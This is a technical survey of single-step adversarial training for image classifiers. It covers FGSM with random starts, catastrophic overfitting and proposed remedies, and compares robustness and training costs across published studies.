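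One way to try to prevent label leaking is to use an attack that ignores the true label. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the most effective one-step attack for training on ImageNet moves each image toward the class the network considers least likely. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels, and argues that it can always happen in networks trained on one-step examples. This is plausible, since a network's own prediction usually matches the label and so leaks much the same information.

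Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM training with PGD training. At their large budgets, the FGSM-trained networks fitted the FGSM examples but did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. They attributed this to the very restricted set of examples that FGSM produces. They considered FGSM training reasonable only at smaller budgets, where the two attacks find similar examples.

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a network can lower its loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so curved near each image that a single gradient leads to harmless changes. They found the second outcome in the ImageNet network from Kurakin and colleagues. A one-step attack from the clean image gave an error rate of 26.6%. Taking a small random step first raised this to 64.8%, more than the 58.3% from two gradient steps without a random one.

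They also tried training with this randomised attack, which moves every pixel up or down by ε/2 at random, computes the gradient there, and takes a gradient-sign step of another ε/2. On MNIST, the resulting network had over 90% accuracy against the attack it trained on, but only 18.0% under twenty-step PGD. Wong and colleagues returned to the idea of a random start after this failure.

### The algorithm

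Their method, FGSM-RS, draws each pixel's starting change uniformly from the whole budget:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← random values between −ε and ε
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    clip δ to the range from −ε to ε
    h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
```

One-step training from a random start is PGD training with a single step and a much larger step size α. Wong and colleagues recommend α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Generating the random values takes almost no compute, so an update still takes two passes.

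FGSM-RS differs from the earlier randomised attack in its distribution of starting points and its step length. To separate the effects of these changes, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks with all four combinations at a budget of 0.3, using ten random seeds for each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy under PGD.

| Starting change per pixel | Step ε/2 | Step ε |
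|---|---|---|
| Either −ε/2 or ε/2 | 34.58% ± 36.06 | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform from −ε to ε | 72.92% ± 10.40 | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The uniform start makes a larger difference than the longer step, which helps only when the start is uniform. The very wide spread in the top row means that some runs produced fairly robust networks and others produced networks with almost no robustness.

The MNIST networks were also small enough for an exact solver to prove, without relying on an attack, whether any allowed change to an image alters the prediction. At a budget of 0.1, Wong and colleagues verified 96.8% robust accuracy for FGSM-RS and 96.7% for training with forty-step PGD. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the solver doesn't follow gradients. At 0.3, exact verification would have taken too long, so they measured accuracy under a PGD attack, which was 88.77% for the FGSM-RS network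 and 89.90% for the PGD-trained one.

### The ablation on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, a harder test, Wong and colleagues trained a version of ResNet-18 for 30 epochs at 8/255, varying the starting point and the step size. They measured robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
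| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Starting from the perturbation left over from the previous batch works almost as well as a random start, even though that perturbation was computed for different images. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier fast method, reuses perturbations this way, which led Wong and colleagues to suspect that any non-zero start would work.

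In a finer sweep of step sizes, robustness rose up to 10/255 and fell to zero for steps above 11/255. These failures can't be detected from clean accuracy, which was normal for the two networks with no robustness. Both networks suffered catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss during one-step training of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks. Stopping training before the collapse left 38.86% robust accuracy with a clean start and 40.38% with the 16/255 step, but clean accuracy was only about 71%.

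### Does one step match PGD?

Wong and colleagues claim that FGSM-RS is "as effective as" PGD training. Their best network matches the 45.8% accuracy under attack that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, and it was tested against a stronger attack, since the older figure comes from twenty steps without restarts. But the older network is a weak baseline because it was trained well past its peak robustness.

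A fairer comparison in the same ablation uses the same network and accelerated training techniques for both methods. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 68.8 minutes, while FGSM-RS reached 46.06% in 12.17 minutes. FGSM-RS was 1.4 percentage points more accurate on clean images. It trained almost six times as fast, partly because it ran for 30 epochs and PGD training ran for 40.

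Two other groups found similar gaps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compared FGSM-RS with ten-step PGD training over five seeds. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, gave PGD training a longer schedule with early stopping and tested a larger network. All the robust accuracies below are against PGD attacks with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

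| Experiment | FGSM-RS: clean | FGSM-RS: robust | PGD training: clean | PGD training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 82.46% | 50.69% |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 45.10% | 81.88% | 50.04% |
| Li, Jana and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 83.41% | 46.14% | 83.43% | 51.74% |
| Li, Jana and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 85.21% | 46.36% | 85.27% | 54.10% |

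Clean accuracy is nearly equal in the last two rows, so a different balance between clean and robust accuracy can't explain the gap. The larger network raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points with PGD training but only 0.2 with FGSM-RS. The longer schedule explains some of the difference, but FGSM-RS can't simply be trained for that long because it tends to collapse.

The gap was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, where FGSM-RS reached 19.96% and PGD training reached 21.62%. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS was slightly more robust than PGD training (27.50% against 26.60%), but its clean accuracy was more than six points lower.

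FGSM-RS provides real robustness. Under AutoAttack, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 42.80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.3 points below its accuracy under PGD, and AutoAttack lowers the scores of many other defences by a similar amount. They also found that all the methods they compared, including FGSM training from the clean image, performed almost equally well at budgets up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. The claim of parity therefore holds at small budgets, but at the standard 8/255 on CIFAR-10, single-step training loses about five to six points on a ResNet-18 and more on a larger network.

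### How much time the single step saves

The paper reports a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training. The public code from Mądry and colleagues took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the time saved did not come from using fewer attack steps.

Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly and cheaply. The first is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls to zero. It lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does some calculations with 16-bit numbers because recent graphics cards process them much faster than 32-bit ones. Both techniques also work with PGD training, as the times to reach 45% robust accuracy show.

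| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| PGD training, accelerated | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| FGSM-RS, accelerated | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Accelerating PGD training cut the total time by a factor of about 280. Replacing its seven steps with one then cut it by a further factor of 2.8. An epoch of FGSM-RS was about four times as fast as an epoch of PGD, as expected since it uses two passes instead of eight, but FGSM-RS needed 50% more epochs to reach the target. The choice of target also favors FGSM-RS, because none of its CIFAR-10 networks in the ablation reached 50%, so there would be no time to report for it at that target.

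The factor of 280 is the product of roughly 20 from fewer epochs and 14 from faster ones. Part of the 14 comes from a smaller network, because the original code trains one with ten times the standard width. On ImageNet, mixed precision alone shortened FGSM-RS training from 14.6 to 12.1 hours, or by 17%. The smaller network therefore probably contributes more to the faster epochs on CIFAR-10 than mixed precision does, although the gain from mixed precision depends on the network and software settings.

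### ImageNet

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12 hours with four consumer graphics cards. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, it had 60.90% clean and 43.43% robust accuracy. Another ResNet-50, trained the same way at 4/255, had 55.45% and 30.18%. Training took only 15 epochs. The first six used small images, so they took 20 minutes each, compared with 96 minutes per epoch in the last phase.

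This showed that adversarial training on ImageNet was affordable for a small laboratory. It doesn't show that the random start was necessary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the training with and without it:

| Budget | FGSM from the clean image | FGSM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

At both perturbation budgets that Wong and colleagues used, ordinary FGSM training did not collapse and was slightly more robust than training from a random start. Each result comes from a single run because of the compute required, so the one-point difference at 2/255 means little. But the ImageNet result evidently took so little compute because of the single step and the fast schedule, not the random start.

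### What the random start does to one pixel

The random start changes the training examples, as a calculation for one pixel shows. If the pixel's gradient is positive wherever the search starts, the step always increases the pixel's value. FGSM from the clean image then changes the pixel by exactly ε. FGSM-RS starts at a random change u between −ε and ε, adds the step size α, and caps the total change at ε.

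With α = ε, half of the starting points are above zero, and these all end at ε after clipping. The other half end somewhere between 0 and ε, at ε/2 on average. The mean final change is therefore ½ · ε + ½ · ε/2 = 0.75ε. For any step size up to 2ε, the same reasoning gives

mean change = α − α² / (4ε)

Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive a matching formula for the average squared change, which determines the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation:

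mean squared change = −α³ / (6ε) + α² / 2 + ε² / 3

Its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) change, is the size of a constant change to every pixel that would give the same length.

| Step size α | Pixels that end at the edge | Range of final changes | Mean change | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 50% | 0 to ε | 0.75ε | 0.82ε |
| 1.25ε | 62.5% | 0.25ε to ε | 0.86ε | 0.89ε |
| 2ε | 100% | always ε | ε | ε |

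A step of 2ε carries every pixel to the edge of the allowed range from any starting point, so the starting point affects the final change only through the direction of the gradient. With the recommended step, the random start makes the changes both more varied and smaller on average. Each of the two main explanations for why FGSM-RS works is based on one of these effects.

### More varied examples or shorter perturbations?

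Wong and colleagues think training examples need to cover the whole budget. FGSM from the clean image moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, and the randomised attack from Tramèr and colleagues moves each one by either 0 or ε, so training never includes the values in between. Both failures in the CIFAR-10 ablation involved examples at the edge of the budget. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful changes also tended to lie further inside the budget than they did for a robust network, in the region the training examples had not covered.

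Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this with PGD training. After the ten-step search, they set every pixel's change to −ε or ε, so the network never trained on smaller changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Smaller changes are therefore unnecessary, at least when a multi-step search determines the sign of each pixel's change.

Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. FGSM assumes that the loss is linear between the start and the end of the step, and for a smooth loss the error grows with the square of the distance. At α = 1.25ε, the random start reduces the average squared length of the perturbation by 21%. To test whether distance matters in real networks, they took perturbations at the edge of the budget and set a growing share of the pixel changes back to zero. The linear approximation improved as the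 perturbations became shorter, even though the largest change to any pixel was still ε.

If the length of the perturbation is what matters, a shorter step from the clean image should work as well as a random start. At a budget of 8/255, the RMS change of FGSM-RS is about 7/255, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a plain FGSM step of 7/255 and no random start. This model reached 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step. This is strong evidence that a random start isn't essential on CIFAR-10.

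The argument has a small gap. FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random start, not at the clean image, so the linear approximation has to hold over the distance from that start to the final point. For a pixel with a fixed gradient sign, the RMS distance is 0.82ε with a step of ε, 0.95ε with 1.25ε, and 1.15ε with 2ε. Correcting for this helps the explanation, because 2ε, the step size that failed, is the only one of the three that requires extrapolating further than plain FGSM, which moves each pixel by ε.

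However, length doesn't seem to explain everything. All three networks in the comparison with the 7/255 step used early stopping, which can hide a later collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that, without early stopping, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and FGSM-RS up to 9/255. If only length mattered, the RMS change of 0.89ε in FGSM-RS should raise the limit by only about an eighth, to somewhere below 8/255. At 9/255, the RMS change of FGSM-RS is 8/255, longer than the perturbations at which plain FGSM fails.

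Perturbation length also does not easily explain the results of the MNIST experiment with four combinations. With a step of ε, a pixel that starts at −ε/2 or ε/2 ends at ε/2 or ε after clipping, so its mean change is 0.75ε. The uniform start gives the same mean change and a nearly equal RMS change (0.82ε, compared with 0.79ε). But mean robust accuracy was 26.5% with one start and 86.2% with the other. The variety of the starting points seems to matter in its own right here. Small networks on nearly black-and-white digits may behave differently from a ResNet on photographs.

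Neither explanation accounts for the ImageNet result at 6/255, where FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and plain FGSM did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that this contradicts their results on smaller images, but they didn't repeat the run with other seeds. On CIFAR-10, much of the random start's benefit probably comes from shorter perturbations, and some from the randomness itself.

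Li, Jana and colleagues suggest that further benefit may be that random starts help the attack find useful gradients again after a sudden loss of robustness. They measured robustness every ten batches instead of once per epoch, and found that even a successful FGSM-RS run suddenly lost robustness near the end of training, then regained it within a few batches. On their account, FGSM-RS usually recovers from the collapse rather than preventing it, and recovery becomes less likely as training goes on.

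## Why one-step training can suddenly fail

Catastrophic overfitting usually takes less than one epoch. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Between one epoch and the next, accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the fall took 75 batches while clean accuracy kept rising.

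A separate record, with weights saved every 100 batches, compares the last healthy network with the first collapsed one.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means the two attacks change the image in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are at right angles. By the end, the training attack's direction is no closer to PGD's than random noise would be.

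The directions separate before robustness falls. When Pan measured them every 50 batches, their cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 dropped only afterward. Of the validation images that the network initially classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The true class initially had only a small lead on most of these early failures, and a second, independently trained network failed on its images in a similar order.

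The collapse doesn't show up in the usual training figures or under a weak attack. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, the accuracy of Pan's network rose to 86% while PGD-10 attacks were succeeding against it. Unlike robust overfitting, in which robustness on the training images keeps rising, the collapse removes robustness on those images too.

### How the step stops finding harmful changes

FGSM is reliable only where the loss is nearly linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this linearity with gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at the clean image and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. A ResNet-18 with random initial weights had an alignment of 0.85, so one step works well at the start of training.

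In their FGSM run, the collapse came around epoch 23. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so extra attack steps would have found examples with only slightly higher loss.

The failure then sustains itself. Once the single step overshoots the peak, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, the weight update uses a harmless image, so it does nothing to lower the peak. Training is now close to ordinary training on slightly altered images, which improves clean accuracy but gives no protection against PGD.

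The bend is visible when the step length varies. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a collapsed network under FGSM steps of different lengths. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was still high at 6/255, so a much smaller change in the same direction lowered accuracy more. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting" because the network has adapted to particular step lengths instead of to the whole budget.

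A very small network can collapse too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one with a single convolutional layer and four filters, with a perturbation size of 10/255. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting this filter's weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

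The effect comes from the filter's ReLU units, which pass a gradient only when they are on. Suppose a filter is applied to 100 image patches and is on for four of them. With noise added, it is on for 50, including two of the original four. If all patches have equal weight, the cosine between the gradients with and without noise is 2/√(4 · 50), or about 0.14. The gradient at one point is then a poor predictor of the gradient a short distance away. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

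### Larger budgets and longer training

A random start delays the collapse but doesn't remove its cause. On CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS already had no robustness at 10/255. The table shows the average robust accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured at the end of training, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. The table also includes GradAlign, a penalty that keeps the gradients aligned.

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
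|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

Early stopping recovers part of the lost robustness. With it, FGSM-RS reached 22.24% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD. But early stopping often lowers clean accuracy, as it did at 8/255.

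The budget at which FGSM-RS fails also depends on the data. On SVHN it had no robustness even at 8/255, although its clean accuracy was 95.38%. Ten-step PGD training reached 52.08% robust accuracy there.

Longer training triggers the collapse at a perturbation budget where short training works. Li, Jana and colleagues ran FGSM-RS with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule at 8/255, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. The runs that lasted past the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 50, had by then become more robust than the usual 30-epoch version, so a longer schedule would improve FGSM-RS if training didn't collapse. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, saw a similar delay: plain FGSM training collapsed around epoch 20 and FGSM-RS between epochs 70 and 74.

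### Does multi-step training fail in the same way?

Two-step PGD training can also fail at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, its robust accuracy averaged 9.92% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs collapsed and others stayed fairly robust. On SVHN at 12/255, the average was 14.30% with a similar spread. GradAlign raised these averages to 29.80% and 31.26% and removed most of the variation, which suggests that two-step training fails for the same reason as one-step training. "Free" adversarial training, which updates the weights at every attack step, also fell to zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255.

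Ten-step PGD training did not collapse at any perturbation budget that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested, up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. Jia and colleagues saw no collapse in 110 epochs of two-step training at 8/255.

The length of each step could explain this pattern. At 16/255, the two-step attack moves 8/255 per step, the same distance as plain FGSM at the standard budget, where FGSM training collapses. The ten-step attack moves only 3.2/255 before computing a new gradient. Plain FGSM training works with steps of up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10, and the ten-step attack would exceed that only at budgets above 30/255. Budgets that large have little practical use, since even with GradAlign, an FGSM-trained network had only 23% clean accuracy at 32/255.

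### Penalties that keep the single step accurate

GradAlign adds a term to the FGSM training loss that is small when gradient alignment is high:

Ω = E[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is a random change within the budget, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, so it doesn't push the network toward small gradients. Small gradients can make a loss flat without making it straight.

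The choice of penalty seems to matter most at large perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with two older penalties, one on the size of the input gradient and one on how much the gradient changes along the FGSM step. At 8/255, all three prevented the collapse and gave about 47% robust accuracy. At 16/255, GradAlign gave 28.88%, the gradient-change penalty 25.38%, and the gradient-size penalty 13.64%, with large differences between seeds for the last.

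Training with the penalty takes about three times as long as with FGSM, because the penalty itself contains gradients and the weight update has to differentiate through them. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255, confirming that the robustness was real. Training for up to 200 epochs at 8/255 caused no collapse, though robust accuracy declined slightly, as it does in robust overfitting.

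GradAlign may be less reliable than these results suggest. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to train three networks at 16/255, and all three ended with no robustness to PGD. The penalty weight, λ, could explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw collapses at 16/255 when λ was small, and they used a value ten times as large as the one they used at 8/255.

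Abnormal adversarial examples regularization (AAER), by Lin, Yu and Liu, targets the harmful training examples more directly. An example is abnormal if the attack lowers its loss, as FGSM did in the one-dimensional example. These abnormal examples multiply during a collapse, and AAER penalises them.

The drawback is that abnormal examples appear only after the loss surface has already become curved. Teymourian and colleagues tracked one FGSM run in which gradient alignment began to fall before the share of abnormal examples rose. AAER reached 17.18% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, but only 1.89% on PathMNIST, a medical-image dataset.

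### Changing where the step starts

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues (2022), starts from stronger random noise than FGSM-RS and does not clip the result back to the budget, so some training images change by more than ε. In the benchmark results that Pan reports, N-FGSM reached 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with little variation between seeds. It did worse in Teymourian and colleagues' tests on other data, with 15.52% on ImageNet-100 and 1.90% on PathMNIST.

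N-FGSM's success on CIFAR-10 weakens the argument that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. With noise uniform between −ε and ε, a step of ε and no clipping, the average squared change per pixel is ε²/3 + ε², so the RMS change is about 1.15ε. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by ε, and the stronger noise in N-FGSM makes the RMS change even larger than 1.15ε. Both methods take a step of ε from the point where they compute the gradient. Neither the size of the total change nor the size of the step explains why N-FGSM stays robust where plain FGSM collapses, so the variety of the examples probably matters too.

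Jia and colleagues looked for better starting points than noise. They noticed that the share of training examples that fooled the network dropped sharply when FGSM and FGSM-RS collapsed, but not in two-step PGD training. Two-step PGD amounts to FGSM from a starting point that is already adversarial, and computing that point costs an extra gradient. Their method, FGSM-PGI, reuses old perturbations instead. It has three versions:

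- **FGSM-BP** starts from the perturbations of the previous batch.
- **FGSM-EP** starts from the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch.
- **FGSM-MEP** combines the image's gradient signs from all earlier epochs and gives recent ones more weight.

For FGSM-MEP, write s for an image's starting change, g for the gradient there and m for the running combination of signs. After each attack, the method prepares the next epoch's start:

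m ← μ · m + sign(g)

s ← Π[ s + α · sign(m) ]

The decay factor μ controls how quickly old signs lose influence, and the projection Π keeps the starting point within the budget. A pixel whose gradient has pointed up in most epochs therefore starts high, even if the latest gradient points down. The last two versions need memory for every training image, but no version requires computing an extra gradient.

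FGSM-PGI also penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs at the start and end of the step, which discourages sharp changes between them. On CIFAR-10, the final networks from the three versions had 47.17%, 46.83% and 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, respectively, and none collapsed. At 16/255, however, FGSM-MEP collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

LIET ("label information elimination"), which Pan published with three co-authors in 2025, uses starting points that don't depend on the true label. This addresses the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues observed. In the benchmark, LIET had 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, again with little variation between seeds.

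### Choosing the step length from the curvature

SORA, a method from Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts how far the attack moves. It compares the slope of the loss at the start of the step with the slope at the end. If the slopes are equal, the loss is linear along the step and a long step is safe. If the slope at the end is negative, the step has passed the peak.

For a loss with constant curvature, two slopes are enough to locate the peak. Let r be the slope at the end of a step of length α, divided by the slope at the start. The slope falls by a share 1 − r over this distance, so it reaches zero at

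α\* = α / (1 − r)

In the one-dimensional example, the loss is 6δ − δ² and its slope is 6 at the clean image. After a step of 2, the slope is 2, so r = 1/3 and α\* = 2/(2/3) = 3, where the loss peaks. After the overshooting FGSM step of 8, the slope is −10, so r = −5/3 and α\* = 8/(8/3) = 3 again.

For an image, the slopes are taken along the direction p = sign(g), where g is the input gradient at the random start:

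r = pᵀg′ / ‖g‖₁

Here g′ is the input gradient at the attacked image, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of g. The backward pass for the weight update already computes nearly all of g′, so getting it takes almost no extra computation. But g′ is available only after the attack finishes, so SORA keeps a running average of r and uses it to set the step length for the next batch. It also replaces α in the formula with a constant, 0.02, and caps the result at 2ε. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between zero and α\*, and the method does not clip the total change to the budget.

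On CIFAR-10, SORA's step length stayed at its cap for nearly all of training. With a cap of 16/255, the step length reaches the cap whenever the slope at the end of the step is more than about 68% of the slope at the start. SORA then works much like training with random step lengths, and its curvature estimate hardly matters. The estimate was essential on PathMNIST, where the step length changed throughout training. Removing the step-length adjustment there reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%.

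SORA reached 35.54% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 18.56% on ImageNet-100. Teymourian and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for each method on every dataset, which favours methods that need little tuning. They report searching for better settings for the older methods, but finding none that worked on PathMNIST without much worse results on other datasets.

The cosine between the same two gradients, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, provides an early warning. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Unlike GradAlign's cosine, it can be computed without an additional gradient.

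### Repairing a network after the collapse

A collapsed network can regain its robustness quickly if the attack becomes useful again. Li, Jana and colleagues trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness on validation images dropped suddenly. The network collapsed and recovered several times and was still robust at the end, without any random start.

The full method adds the random start, which makes collapses less frequent. Every 20 batches, it checks robust accuracy on validation data, and if this has fallen by more than ten points, it trains on ten-step PGD examples for the next 20 batches. This made it possible to use the longer training schedule, on which FGSM-RS collapses. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.43%, about two points above ordinary FGSM-RS and three below PGD training. A network tested just after recovery had about 40% accuracy under several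 attacks, including 38.68% under FAB, so it had not merely learned to resist the PGD examples used for recovery.

Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with averaged weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than eight points below its best value. During the collapse, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10, while the current weights lost their accuracy. In healthy runs, validation accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best value, but in the first epoch of every collapse it was at least 9.6 points below.

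The underlying method adds two penalties to FGSM training, both on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Computing them takes an extra forward pass. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two reached about 50.7%. With the reset, four runs averaged 50.45%.

Only one of those four runs triggered the reset. It ended at 50.61%. With a ten-point threshold, the same run reset one epoch later and ended at 7.94%, because by then the collapse had damaged the averaged weights too much. Resetting the run at a fixed epoch, without detection, gave 49.99%, which is good evidence that the averaged weights caused the recovery. But Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the main runs never triggered the reset.

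Plain FGSM training gained little from the reset. It reached a final accuracy of 38.34%, no better than using the averaged weights as the final model. Pan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its comparison figures come from a benchmark Pan co-wrote.

### What drives the weights toward collapse?

The loss function's lack of local linearity explains why the one-step attack fails while PGD still succeeds. It also fits the effects of budget and step length, the collapse of two-step training, and the success of GradAlign. But this nonlinearity is part of the collapse itself, so it doesn't explain why training makes the loss nonlinear, or why this happens after twenty epochs rather than two.

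Li, Jana and colleagues propose that random starts help the network recover once the collapse has begun. Some attacks still land where the loss is high, and training on those examples can straighten the loss again. On this account, long runs fail because the network gets better at fitting weak attacks and the learning rate falls. This account also doesn't explain what starts the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues propose that the network learns a shortcut. They compare it to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training images so that the network learns to give a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. On their account, the FGSM perturbation acts as the pattern. The network learns to identify the class from the perturbation through a separate path, and it still uses the ordinary path for clean images. This explains why a collapsed network can be more accurate on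 attacked images than on clean ones, as with one CIFAR-100 network that had 47.41% accuracy under FGSM and 39.40% on clean images. It also explains why training would collapse, since the shortcut lowers the loss.

Tests by Zhao and colleagues support parts of this account. Penalising perturbation patterns shared by images of the same class prevented FGSM-RS from collapsing at 16/255. After a collapse, one epoch of training the whole network on clean images reversed it, although they note that such repairs tend to be temporary. However, the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, whereas patterns that identify the class should keep them apart. They also acknowledge that class-specific patterns make up only a small part of the perturbations.

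They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and they penalise these with

Σ exp( |w − w̄| / w̄ − 10 ) · |w − w̄|

where w̄ is the average absolute weight in a layer, and the sum covers the weights of all convolutional layers. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The exponential leaves ordinary weights almost untouched. It is about 0.0001 for a weight twice the average and 2.7 for a weight twelve times the average. At 16/255, this kept all three FGSM-RS runs stable, with 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary penalty on squared weights did not prevent the collapse.

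The oversized filter in the four-filter network fits this finding, but Pan's measurements suggest that the damage is more widespread in a ResNet-18. When Pan restored the 20% of weight tensors that accounted for most of the change during a collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for a healthy network. The two results don't strictly conflict, since a few large weights in each layer could still cause much of the damage.

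Pan's own explanation is that training has no reason to cause the collapse and no reason to undo it. To test this, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w:

w(t) = w̄ + t · (w − w̄)

with t running from 0 to 1. After the collapse, robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that random variation between batches carries the weights along a direction that hardly affects the loss. The average changes more slowly, so it stays robust for longer. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four cases and not at all in the other seven.

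The flat loss is weaker evidence than it looks. Pan's protocol uses label smoothing, which gives the true class a target probability below 100%. With a smoothing of 0.4 spread evenly over ten classes, a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.44, while guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a loss that stays within 7.5% of 1.8 could still vary over nearly a third of that range. The line also starts at the averaged weights rather than the current weights just before the collapse, so it doesn't directly show how much the collapse reduced the loss.

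Two other observations suggest that the loss does favour the collapse, at least in plain FGSM training. First, accuracy under FGSM doubled when Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network collapsed, which would normally lower the training loss a great deal. Second, Pan attributes the failure of the reset on plain FGSM to a persistent bias in the drift that eventually shifts the average too, and random variation alone would not produce such a bias. The penalties in Pan's base method may remove the bias, so drift could still explain the collapses there. A simple check would be to compare the unsmoothed training loss of the current weights just before and just after a collapse.

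## What extra attack steps buy and what they cost

Each attack step adds a pass, meaning one forward and one backward computation through the network. The number of passes per weight update gives a rough estimate of how much computation a method needs.

| Training | Passes per weight update | With ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | n/a |
| FGSM-RS | 2 | n/a |
| PGD with K steps | K + 1 | 11 |
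| TRADES with K steps | about K + 2 | about 12 |

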